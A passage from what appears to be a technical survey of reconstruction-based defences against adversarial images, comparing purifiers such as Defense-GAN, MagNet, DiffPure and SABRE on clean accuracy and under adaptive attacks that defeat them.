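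In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question how real the faint patterns are. They trained several kinds of network on images containing only these non-robust features, then measured how well a simple classifier could identify the class from what each network had learned. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, supervised training reached 65% of the accuracy it gets from natural images, while a diffusion model reached only 14%. When the images contained only robust features, the figures were 88% and 86%. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts that suit one way of training. If they are right, a diffusion purifier may well discard patterns that the classifier relies on, because diffusion models learn so little from them. This is a guess, since the experiment didn't test reconstructions.

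### Retraining the classifier or protecting the class

One response is to train the classifier on reconstructions, so that it learns to recognize blurred strokes and stops relying on patterns that $g$ removes. Ilyas and colleagues did something similar by redrawing each training image to match only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. A classifier trained normally on the redrawn images was fairly accurate on ordinary test images, both clean and attacked. Li and colleagues later found that this robustness was limited under AutoAttack, so the redrawing had removed less of the weakness than it first seemed. Retraining also can't recover lost label information. In the example with 784 faint features, no classifier can exceed 90% accuracy once those features are removed. Retraining also means that the owner can no longer leave the classifier unchanged, which was a convenience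 of reconstruction.

The other approach is to choose which information $g$ keeps. HGD does this by comparing the classifier's features instead of pixels. Yang and colleagues train a VAE together with a classifier that takes its latent code as input, and give the classification loss a weight of 8 so that the code retains the class. At test time, their purifier adjusts the image to increase the VAE's usual training objective. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) does not change the purifier's training and instead uses the classifier's confidence to guide the diffusion process. It aims for a probable image that is neither so close to the attacked one that the perturbation might survive, nor so far away that the class might change.

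Using the classifier to guide reconstruction may reinforce its error, because the attacker has already made it confident in the wrong class and the guidance moves the image towards higher confidence. The argument for using it anyway is that classifiers are more reliable on images that resemble natural ones, so the guidance should improve as the image gets cleaner. That depends on the early steps removing enough of the attack before the classifier has much influence on the reconstruction.

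## How much is lost in practice: image fidelity and clean accuracy

The clearest measurements of what reconstruction loses come from experiments that change one setting of a defence and hold the rest fixed. Samangouei and colleagues ran such experiments on Defense-GAN, which searches a generator's outputs for the image nearest to the one it receives. They varied the number of search steps $L$, the number of random starts $R$ and the attack budget. The attacker used FGSM on a substitute classifier and did not account for the search.

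### Searching longer and from more starting points

The table gives accuracy with ten starts and an attack budget of 0.3, for a classifier trained on reconstructions.

| Search steps $L$ | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% | 80.4% | 40.4% |
| 50 | 95.7% | 85.2% | 86.8% | 44.1% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% | 91.0% | 48.1% |
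| 200 | 98.6% | 92.1% | 91.5% | 51.2% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% | 94.9% | 51.3% |
| 800 | 99.3% | 93.2% | 95.9% | 55.2% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% | 96.4% | 53.4% |

Clean accuracy keeps rising with $L$, but accuracy under attack peaks and then drops. The search minimises the distance to the attacked image, so once it has matched the content, it can only get closer by copying some of the perturbation. The drop is well outside the reported variation between runs on MNIST, but not on Fashion-MNIST.

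Adding starts is a better use of computation than adding steps. With $L = 100$ on MNIST, going from one start to 20 raised accuracy under attack from 53.3% to 94.6% and clean accuracy from 70.4% to 99.7%. Both final figures are higher than any in the MNIST columns above, although 20 starts of 100 steps take only an eighth as many steps in total as ten starts of 1,600.

With $L = 400$ and ten starts, accuracy depended on the attack budget as follows:

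| Budget | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 98.6% | 88.4% |
| 0.15 | 98.4% | 82.7% |
| 0.20 | 97.7% | 74.9% |
| 0.25 | 96.4% | 63.8% |
| 0.30 | 93.1% | 51.3% |

Samangouei and colleagues found that even people struggle to identify the clothing in Fashion-MNIST images at the largest perturbation budgets, so the defence accounts for only part of the decline on this dataset.

The clean accuracy figures for Fashion-MNIST look too high. Defense-GAN reaches 96.4%, but the best undefended classifier in the same paper reaches 93.5%, and Samangouei and colleagues don't explain the difference. The trend in these figures is probably more reliable than their exact values. On MNIST, *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) reran the defence with 200 steps and ten starts. The classifier scored 99.3% on the original test images and 97.1% on the generator's output, a loss of about two points.

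### Training the classifier on reconstructions

Samangouei and colleagues expected that with a good enough generator, it wouldn't matter whether the classifier was trained on originals or on reconstructions. This was nearly true on MNIST. At $L = 200$, clean accuracy was 97.1% after training on originals and 98.6% after training on reconstructions, and at $L = 1{,}600$ the two were practically equal. The gap was wider on Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy was 83.7% and 91.5% respectively at $L = 200$, and 56.0% and 84.3% with a single start of 100 steps. Retraining therefore helped most when the reconstructions were poor.

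The advantage disappeared under attack. Samangouei and colleagues tested eight pairings of classifier and substitute on Fashion-MNIST, and the classifier trained on original images did better in five.

Li and Ji found that retraining the classifiers on reconstructed images helped more consistently with Defense-VAE, which reconstructs in a single pass. Averaged over several attacks on the classifier alone, accuracy rose from 94.9% to 96.1% on MNIST, from 79.2% to 84.5% on Fashion-MNIST and from 44.3% to 48.8% on CIFAR-10. The undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers averaged 78.6% on clean images, so retraining closed only a small part of the gap. The classifiers' unfamiliarity with reconstructed images was evidently not the main cause of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10.

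### How far the purifier may move an image

Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, limit directly how much their defence can change the picture. Like the method of Kalaria and colleagues, PurSAMERE keeps the received image and adjusts its pixels until a denoiser reconstructs it well. The difference is that PurSAMERE averages the error over random noise:

$$R(x;\sigma) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_n\big\|x - g(x+n)\big\|^2, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

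If $g$ is the best possible denoiser and the noise is small, this is approximately

$$R(x;\sigma) \approx d + \sigma^2\,\|\nabla \log p(x)\|^2 + 2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla^2 \log p(x)\big),$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values. The second term alone could leave an image stuck between two peaks of the density, as Kalaria and colleagues' method could. The third term measures curvature and is negative at a peak, so it favours peaks over the low ground between them. It can't guarantee that the adjustment ends at one.

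The adjusted image must stay within a chosen L2 distance, or radius, of the received image. An L-infinity attack of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 size of at most 1.74, so all three radii that Hoang and colleagues tried are large enough for the adjustment to undo it.

| Radius | Clean accuracy | PGD on the classifier alone | Attack on the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.2% | 87.9% | 48.2% |
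| 2.5 | 88.5% | 86.7% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

A larger radius lowers accuracy on clean images by 5.5 points but raises it by about 21 points against an attacker who knows the defence. Against an attacker unaware of the defence, it only lowers accuracy, so a defender who tested only that case would choose the smallest radius.

The figures in the last column may be too high. The attack took 20 steps and ran the real purifier at each step, but it computed gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. That approximation probably gets worse as the purifier moves images further, so part of the gain could come from a weaker attack. Hoang and colleagues also ran a 200-step attack on 1,000 images, and accuracy at radius 3 was still 67.9%, but that attack used the same approximation.

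Noise plays a similar role in diffusion purifiers. When Nie and colleagues raised DiffPure's noise time from 0.075 to 0.1, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.0% to 89.0%, while accuracy under an attack with approximate gradients rose from 77.4% to 81.4%. *ADBM* (2024) also reports that more noise steadily lowered clean accuracy and raised accuracy under attack. The sampler used to remove the noise also affects both accuracies. With 100 reverse steps, a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step gave 90.5% on clean images and 45.8% under a stronger attack, while DDIM, which normally adds none, gave 93.5% and 41.2%.

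Noise doesn't have to lower clean accuracy if the purifier can recover the content from another source. Nguyen and colleagues varied NADD's starting noise from 0.5 to 32 and found little change in clean accuracy, because NADD later pulls the picture back towards the received image. Clean accuracy fell when they stopped this correction earlier or added more noise during the reverse process.

### What image-quality scores miss

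Researchers often judge reconstructions with general measures of image quality. The usual ones are:

- Mean squared error (MSE): the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values.
- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR): the same error in decibels, $-10\log_{10}(\mathrm{MSE})$ for pixel values from 0 to 1, so higher is better.
- Structural similarity (SSIM): a comparison of brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, with 1 for identical images.
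- Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS): the difference between features that a trained network computes from the two images, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. Lower is better.
- Fréchet inception distance (FID): the difference between the network features of a whole set of outputs and those of a set of real images. Lower is better.

None of these measures uses the class label. FID doesn't compare a reconstruction with its own original, so a model that returned a random real photograph for every input could get an excellent score.

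PSNR indicates how much purifiers change a picture. An attack that moves every value by 8/255 gives a PSNR of 30.1 decibels. Chen and Lu measured 25.5 decibels for DiffPure on ImageNet, so its output is typically farther from the original than that attacked image. The table lists their quality scores alongside accuracy on ImageNet. The attacker ran AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255 on the classifier alone.

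| Purifier | PSNR | SSIM | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80.9% | 0% |
| MAEP | 34.8 | 0.93 | 78.0% | 73.9% |
| DDA | 25.5 | 0.75 | 77.9% | 1.4% |
| DiffPure | 25.5 | 0.73 | 70.0% | 67.1% |

DDA, a diffusion method for repairing ordinary damage such as blur, has almost the same quality scores as DiffPure. Its clean accuracy is eight points higher, but it gives almost no protection against attacks. Chen and Lu took DiffPure's accuracy figures from another paper, so the test conditions may have differed somewhat. MAEP, which was trained on pairs of attacked and clean images, has the same clean accuracy as DDA, although its PSNR is more than nine decibels higher. DDA may get these results because it uses a blurred copy of the received image as a guide, which could preserve the coarse part of both the content and the attack.

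Clean accuracy can also understate the damage, because test images usually resemble the purifier's training images. Chen and Lu suspected that purification would do more damage to less familiar images, so they recoloured ImageNet photographs to match the colours of 20 other images. Three diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure, lost about twice as much accuracy from the recolouring as MAEP did. Chen and Lu argue that classifiers often train on images with altered colours, while diffusion models don't, so the purifier pulls unusual colours back towards common ones.

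### More varied images, larger losses

MagNet's loss of clean accuracy was 0.3 points on MNIST and 3.8 on CIFAR-10, and other defences show the same pattern. Chen and Lu tested three purifiers on three collections of photographs. These are the clean accuracies:

| Purifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 81.7% | 80.9% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 62.0% | 70.0% |
| DISCO | 89.3% | 69.8% | 77.5% |
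| MAEP | 92.3% | 73.7% | 78.0% |

DiffPure loses about seven points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. Both datasets have images of the same size, so the loss is probably larger on CIFAR-100 because 100 classes require finer distinctions than ten. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, yet all three purifiers lose less there than on CIFAR-100, possibly because its larger photographs show each object with many more pixels.

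Chen and Lu got a puzzling result when they cleaned CIFAR-100 images with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 81.0%, far higher than with a model trained on CIFAR-100, but accuracy under attack was only 40.0%, compared with 61.2% for the CIFAR-100 model. A lower noise setting would produce this pattern, but they don't report one.

A small loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 may mean that the reconstruction changes the images very little. *Defending Adversarial Examples via DNN Bottleneck Reinforcement* (2020) describes an autoencoder defence whose accuracy was 93.2% on clean images but 16.8% under an iterated form of FGSM. Training with added noise improved its accuracy under attack and lowered its clean accuracy by about one point. *Delving into Deep Image Prior for Adversarial Defense* (2021) reconstructs each picture with a deep image prior, as Ilyas and colleagues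 did for ImageNet. This lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.9% to 85.6%.

#### GANs do better on faces than on small photographs

For GANs, the variety of the images matters more than their size. In an appendix, Samangouei and colleagues applied Defense-GAN to gender classification on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, at 64 by 64 pixels. They used the same small Wasserstein GAN as for the digits, with one extra layer, and only two random starts. They don't report clean accuracy with the defence, but it can be estimated from accuracy under attack. The four classifiers scored 94.6% to 96.5% on clean images without the defence. With the defence, their accuracy under the milder of two FGSM variants was 2.0 to 3.7 points lower. Unless the attack raised accuracy, reconstruction alone lowered it by no more than those amounts.

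CIFAR-10 images have a quarter as many pixels, but Defense-GAN cut clean accuracy on them from 95% to 44% in the test by Lin and colleagues. Li and Ji also ran the published code on CIFAR-10, and accuracy was between 20% and 52% under attacks on the classifier alone. *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) reports that the objects in Defense-GAN's reconstructions were unrecognisable. A small generator can learn the layout of cropped faces because it is roughly the same in every image, unlike the layout of CIFAR-10's ships, frogs and lorries.

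Nie and colleagues' glasses test on high-resolution faces also covered reconstruction with NVAE, a large variational autoencoder, and with GANs. They found the GANs' latent codes by search, with an encoder, or with an encoder followed by search. The attacker knew about the purifier, used approximate gradients and had a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Reconstruction | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
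|---|---|---|
| NVAE | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| GAN, encoder then search | 99.4% | 26.4% |
| GAN, search only | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| GAN, encoder only | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| DiffPure, noise time 0.5 | 93.8% | 90.6% |

The models that best preserved clean accuracy gave the least protection against adversarial attacks. NVAE kept nearly everything the classifier needed, but it apparently kept the perturbation too. Glasses are a large, obvious feature, so high clean accuracy on this task is weak evidence that the reconstructions preserved finer details.

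### Small text and faces

Researchers who build image generators have measured the loss of fine detail more directly. Many generators use an autoencoder to compress each picture into a short list of codes from a fixed codebook. *TokBench* (2025) introduced a test of whether text stays legible and faces remain recognisable as the same person after these autoencoders reconstruct an image.

*InsightTok* (Yue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses TokBench to compare autoencoders on images of 512 by 512 pixels. The four autoencoders in the table each reduce an image to 1,024 codes from a codebook of 16,384, which take up about 1/440 as much data as the uncompressed image. The PSNR and FID columns use ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the other columns use TokBench.

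| Autoencoder | PSNR | FID | Small text read correctly | All text read correctly | Face similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen | 22.8 | 0.69 | 0.7% | 15.0% | 0.25 |
| O-MAGVIT2 | 23.3 | 1.20 | 1.6% | 20.6% | 0.26 |
| IBQ | 23.4 | 0.64 | 2.3% | 24.2% | 0.27 |
| InsightTok | 23.6 | 0.69 | 16.4% | 53.1% | 0.36 |

LlamaGen and InsightTok have the same FID and differ by less than one decibel in PSNR, but InsightTok preserves more than 20 times as much small text. Even the best reconstruction leaves more than four-fifths of the small text unreadable.

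The general scores miss this because letters cover so little of a picture. If an autoencoder gets 100 pixels of a small word wrong by half the brightness range, the PSNR of an image this size drops from 23.6 by only about 0.1 decibels. The *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) makes the same point about PSNR and SSIM. It instead compares the output of text-recognition software on about 3,000 document images before and after reconstruction.

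InsightTok's advantage comes mainly from its training loss. Yue and colleagues locate text and faces in each training image, then compare the original and reconstructed regions using features from text and face recognisers. HGD, the denoiser that compares a classifier's features instead of pixels, applies the same principle to attacked images. These autoencoders were not built as defences and were not tested against attacks. But a defence that compresses its input as heavily could erase a street sign or the text in a web-page screenshot before the classifier receives the image, even when there is no attack.

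## Adaptive attacks on one-pass reconstruction

An autoencoder or denoiser that cleans an image in one pass is a neural network, like the classifier behind it. Joining the two makes one longer network, $h(x) = f(g(x))$. An attacker who has the weights of both can attack $h$ like any other classifier, using the gradient that the chain rule gives:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)), y\big) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u L\big(f(u), y\big)\Big|_{u = g(x)}.$$

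Here $J_g(x)$ contains the derivative of every output pixel of $g$ with respect to every input pixel. Standard machine-learning software computes the product automatically, using one extra forward and backward pass through $g$ at each step. FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack need no other change.

An attack on $f$ alone leaves out $J_g$ and takes the classifier's gradient at $x$ instead of at $g(x)$. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) that such an attack might miss the defended system's adversarial examples even with unlimited computing time, because it optimises the wrong function. They define a model's obscurity to an attack as its expected loss under the worst permitted perturbation minus its loss under that attack. A high score can mean either that a defence has few adversarial examples or that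 it has high obscurity.

Gu and Rigazio attacked an autoencoder and classifier as one network in 2014. Meng attacked MagNet's reformer the same way in 2017 and succeeded every time, so MagNet's claim to security depended on keeping the autoencoders' weights secret.

### Attacking copies of MagNet's autoencoders

Meng compared MagNet's random choice of autoencoder to choosing a cipher key from more keys than anyone could try. The grey-box test seemed to support the comparison, because a perturbation made for one autoencoder almost always failed on the others.

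Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, gave the attacker the classifier and the design of MagNet, but none of the weights of the defender's 16 autoencoders. The attacker trains 32 different autoencoders and looks for one small change that gets past all of them:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \sum_j \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(R_j(x'))_i - Z(R_j(x'))_t,\, -\kappa\Big) + d \sum_j \max\big(D_j(x') - \tau_j,\, 0\big).$$

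$R_j$ is the attacker's $j$-th reformer. The second term falls as the classifier's score for the attacker's target class $t$ rises relative to the other classes on each reconstruction. $D_j$ is a detector's score and $\tau_j$ is its threshold, so the third term is zero once every local detector accepts the image. The attacker sets $c$ and $d$ by search.

Two settings help the adversarial image transfer to the defender's system. The attacker sets $\kappa = 1$, so the wrong class has to win by a margin. The attacker also sets its copies of the detectors to reject 1% of clean images, while the defender's reject 0.1%, so an image that passes the stricter copies will probably pass the originals. The attacker runs 10,000 gradient steps and then submits the image, without first testing any images on the defender's system. The table gives the results for random target classes, with distortion averaged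 over 1,000 test images.

| Dataset | System | Attack success | Mean L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Classifier alone | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classifier alone | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

MagNet raised the L2 distortion needed for a successful attack by 37% on MNIST, to 2.25, and by 50% on CIFAR-10, to 0.45, but these changes are still small. The MNIST distortion is half the size that Mądry and colleagues thought could confuse a person. The CIFAR-10 distortion is about a quarter of the largest L2 change that fits within the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. Carlini and Wagner did not try to tune the attack, and they expect tuning would lower both distortions.

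The comparison with cipher keys fails because knowing one key doesn't help an attacker find another, whereas autoencoders trained on similar images for the same task learn similar functions. A perturbation made for a single autoencoder with $\kappa = 0$, as in Meng's test, can depend on quirks of that network. A perturbation that fools 32 autoencoders at once has to exploit weaknesses they share, and the defender's autoencoders turned out to have those weaknesses too. A larger collection would therefore add little security, since the attacker doesn't need to know which autoencoder is in use. The third term in the formula also accounts for the detectors, which Meng had left out of the grey-box test.

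Carlini and Wagner's test may not have closely matched Meng's defence. They trained their own MagNet models and don't say whether they used the loss term that Meng used to make the autoencoders differ from one another. Autoencoders that differed more might have required larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner advise anyone who claims grey-box security to train a copy of the defence and attack the copy, because an attacker who lacks the weights can still do better than attacking the classifier alone.

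### Getting past MagNet without knowing about it

MagNet still had its good results against oblivious attackers. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, challenged those with an attack called EAD, computed on the undefended classifier. EAD adds an L1 penalty to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

$$\min_{x'} \; c \cdot h(x') + \|x' - x\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x' - x\|_1,$$

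where $h$ is the Carlini-Wagner term that falls as a wrong class gains the lead. After each gradient step, the attack restores any pixel that has changed by no more than $\beta$ and shrinks the other changes by $\beta$. This concentrates the perturbation on the pixels that matter most to the classifier.

EAD got about 90% of its images past MagNet on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% for the ordinary L2 attack. Lu and colleagues then tried to strengthen MagNet, partly on Meng's advice. They gave the MNIST version the two divergence detectors that the CIFAR-10 version already had and widened the autoencoders from 3 filters per layer to 256. The table gives EAD's best success rate against each version.

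| Version of MagNet | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 90.2% | 79.8% |
| Two more detectors | 55.6% | – |
| Wider autoencoders | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| Both changes | 66.3% | – |

The detectors helped, but the wider autoencoders made MagNet weaker against EAD while making it stronger against the L2 attack. A defender who had tested only the L2 attack would have concluded that the wider autoencoders improved the defense.

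These success rates probably overstate what a truly unaware attacker would achieve. Lu and colleagues tried a range of confidence levels and reported the one that worked best against MagNet, which such an attacker couldn't have identified. The best level was usually 15, close to the levels at which Meng had found both the reformer and the detectors weak. EAD also made larger changes to the images. On MNIST, their average L2 size was 2.80 in the most successful setting, compared with 1.48 for the L2 attack. Carlini and Wagner, who used knowledge of the defence, also needed smaller changes than EAD. Lu and colleagues couldn't reproduce Meng's published results, so their MagNet may have been weaker than the original.

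### Denoisers that enlarge the perturbation

Carlini and Wagner attacked APE-GAN, the GAN-trained denoiser of Shen and colleagues, with the standard objective, changing only $Z(x')$ to $Z(g(x'))$ to include the denoiser. The attack succeeded on every image. The denoiser raised the mean distortion needed from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. In the same paper, they tested a defence that has no reconstruction model and relies mainly on training the classifier with noisy images. Noise training alone raised the distortion needed on MNIST from 2.04 to 2.66, more than APE-GAN did.

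They also measured what APE-GAN did to the attacked images. On average, the attacked images lay 4.3 from the originals, and APE-GAN's reconstructions of them lay 5.8 away. The denoiser had made the images worse, and faint lines that the attack had introduced became more visible after "cleaning". (The paper doesn't explain why 4.3 is so much larger than the mean distortions above, so only the comparison between 4.3 and 5.8 is informative.)

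A linear approximation suggests how this can happen. For a small perturbation,

$$g(x + \delta) - g(x) \approx J_g(x)\,\delta,$$

and the largest singular value of $J_g(x)$ is the most by which $g$ can stretch a perturbation. Training on FGSM images rewards the denoiser for shrinking FGSM perturbations. It puts little pressure on directions that FGSM never uses, and if $g$ stretches even one of those, the attack's gradient will lead to it. The defended system can then be easier to fool than the bare classifier, as Gu and Rigazio found with their autoencoders.

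The denoiser HGD did no better. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, using the code and weights that Liao and colleagues had published. With a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet, accuracy fell to 0%, compared with about 75% when the attack ignored the denoiser. They could also make the classifier output any wrong label they chose. Uesato and colleagues independently brought HGD from 75% to 0% with a budget of only 2/255. HGD had trained on perturbations of up to 16/255, so neither attack succeeded by making larger changes than those used in training.

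### Is it enough to stop attackers who don't know?

Liao and colleagues did not claim that HGD would survive such an attack, and they tested it only against oblivious attackers. They argue that defences against black-box attacks are more desirable because white-box attacks are less likely in practical systems, but they give no evidence of how likely either is.

Athalye and Carlini reply that security against oblivious attackers "is not useful". Carlini had helped define that kind of attacker, but only to show that some defences fail even against an extremely weak one. Many published schemes already withstand such an attacker. A serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place and try to get around it. As they use the term, even a black-box attacker knows which defence is running and lacks only its parameters. In their experience, a scheme that fails against white-box attacks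 usually fails against black-box attacks too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* supports this with ten detection methods, all of which failed against an attacker who trained a copy of the detector on separate data. Those were detectors rather than reconstruction defences, but MagNet failed in the same way.

Someone attacking a commercial image filter may have no access to its weights, no description of the system and only a limited number of tries before the operator notices. The defenders' best argument is that, under those conditions, a defence could be worth having even if it only makes attacks take more time and resources.

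Some evidence supports this. When HGD won the 2017 NIPS competition, the organisers ran it against 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks from other entrants, who had no access to the defences and didn't know which one they would face. Uesato and colleagues, who broke HGD, still cite it as real progress against black-box attackers. But the competition tested HGD only against attackers who couldn't study it, and an unmodified standard attack broke it once its code was public.

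Query limits should help against attackers who have to learn from the system's answers. The method that Uesato and colleagues use, SPSA, needs class scores but no gradients. It draws a random vector $v$ of +1s and −1s, moves the whole image slightly along $v$ and then against it, and compares the two losses:

$$\hat{\nabla} L = \frac{L(x + \eta v) - L(x - \eta v)}{2\eta}\; v.$$

Averaging over many random vectors gives a usable direction. With two queries per vector, 100 vectors per step and 100 steps, the attack takes 20,000 queries for one image, which an operator could notice and block. A query limit would not stop a perturbation prepared entirely on copies, like the one that defeated MagNet. That attacker had the classifier's weights, so the MagNet result does not show how much harder the attack becomes when the classifier is also secret.

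The effort needed to design an attack is a weaker protection, and it is falling. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents attack 51 published implementations of defences of all kinds, for $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. The best agent cut accuracy to less than half its original level on 11 of them, or 21%. Many of the agents' failures had little to do with the quality of the defence. The best agent couldn't get 20 of the 51 programs into a usable form, and no agent broke any of the 16 that used an outdated version of TensorFlow. On 24 defences that researchers had rewritten as clean teaching exercises, the best success rate was 75%. The models date from early 2025 and today's coding agents are far more capable, so 21% is probably much too low now.

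### A defence that failed four times

Sometimes a test that looks adaptive is not. SABRE, a defense accepted in 2024 by IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, denoises an image with a neural network before classifying it. Its developers reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) noticed that they also reported about 93% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image plain grey and so reduce accuracy to chance.

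The cause was one line of code. SABRE's preprocessing was already differentiable, but the evaluation used BPDA to replace its gradient with that of a step that changes nothing. Carlini removed the replacement, and accuracy fell to 0% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The developers then released three revised versions:

- One rounded pixel values with a function whose gradient pointed the wrong way almost everywhere. Substituting a better gradient gave 100% attack success on CIFAR-10.
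- Another rounded inputs to a few levels, which made the gradient exactly zero. Leaving out the rounding while computing the attack, and restoring it for the final test, brought accuracy to 0%.
- With the last version, PGD raised accuracy to 100%. Reversing the direction of its steps lowered accuracy to 4%.

The developers told Carlini that SABRE was meant to withstand only the attacks in their paper, not future ones, but the paper described it as almost as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones. Readers need to know whether a defence is meant to withstand future attacks before they rely on it. For SABRE, the difference was between 89% and 0% robust accuracy.

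### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough recent test of one-pass autoencoders. It tests image-compression networks, which encode a picture compactly and decode it again, by placing each in front of an ImageNet classifier. Some are designed only for low distortion, while others are also designed for realism and generate plausible detail, such as leaf texture, where compression has removed the original. CRDR and MRIC can do either, depending on a setting. HiFiC is a realistic counterpart to Hyperprior.

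The attacks included PGD through the whole system, one that replaces the gradient of $g$ with that of a U-Net trained to imitate $g$, and one designed only to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. The table gives accuracy with a ResNet-50 under attacks with a budget of 4/255 and ten steps. MRIC was tested against fewer attacks.

| Compression network | Clean | Attack on the classifier alone | Strongest attack on the whole system |
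|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 1.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 59.5% | 11.8% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 58.8% | 16.4% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 34.5% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.8% | 51.0% | 26.7% |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.1% | 59.3% | 39.0% |

For every network except Hyperprior, the oblivious attack reduced accuracy by less than four points, while the strongest attack on the whole system reduced it by between 24 and 50. Hyperprior's results show the risk of relying on a single adaptive attack. Ordinary PGD through the whole system left accuracy at 78.8%, and replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers made hardly any difference, so that gradient was useless to the attack. When the attack used the U-Net's gradient instead, accuracy fell to 1.0%.

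Realistic networks kept more of their accuracy, and Räber and colleagues argue that realism itself makes them harder to attack. But ten steps is a short attack. On a sample of 5,000 images with a budget of 4/255, the high-realism CRDR's accuracy fell from 36.1% after ten steps to 20.8% after 100 and 19.2% after 400. The low-realism version's accuracy was 7.7% after 400 steps. With a budget of 8/255, 400 steps reduced accuracy to 6.5% for the high-realism version and 1.5% for the low-realism version. The slow decline from 100 to 400 steps suggests that some of the robustness at 4/255 is real, but a better attack could lower accuracy further. The loss also varied about six times as much around an attacked image with CRDR as with the bare classifier, which makes gradients harder to follow.

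The finding seems to conflict with Ohayon and colleagues' theorem that realistic restorers using no random numbers must react sharply to small changes in their input. Both can hold if the sharp reactions mostly alter invented texture without changing the class. Räber and colleagues did observe that attacks changed such details while the pictures still looked realistic. They also put CRDR in front of 11 already robust classifiers, and it lowered accuracy on all of them.

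The reconstruction step in Matsumura and colleagues' 2026 defence also failed when they attacked the whole defence end to end. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) also uses this harder test, attacking both parts of its defence at once with two kinds of white-box attack and reporting the lower accuracy.

Other recent papers test only oblivious attacks. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested their image-to-image GAN against attacks on the classifier alone. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) runs AutoAttack on an undefended ResNet-50, then cleans the resulting images with a diffusion-based purifier. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, use an even weaker test, a procedurally generated noise pattern that doesn't depend on any network's gradients. Their autoencoder raised the detector's average precision only from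 0.164 to 0.170, compared with 0.289 on clean images, and they acknowledge that they didn't test an attacker who knows about the autoencoder. These examples show that the practice continues, but there seems to be no systematic count of how many new papers report only oblivious attacks.

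## Adaptive attacks on reconstruction by search or random noise

An attacker can differentiate through a one-pass autoencoder with standard software. Defense-GAN's search, PixelDefend's value-by-value replacement and DiffPure's repeated denoising are much harder to differentiate, and all three did well in their first tests. Athalye and colleagues found that many defences appear strong because they obfuscate gradients. Gradient-based attacks on such a defence have no useful gradient to follow, so they fail even when many adversarial examples exist.

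This can happen in three ways. A defence may contain a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. A defence may also behave randomly, so that the gradient for one random draw poorly predicts the gradient for the next. Finally, a long loop multiplies many derivatives together. If each of 200 steps shrinks the gradient by 5%, only about 0.0035% of it remains, and if each step enlarges it by 5%, it grows about 17,000-fold.

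Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of these defenses completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. The attacks did not overturn the claims of the other two papers, which used adversarial training.

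### Three ways to recover a useful gradient

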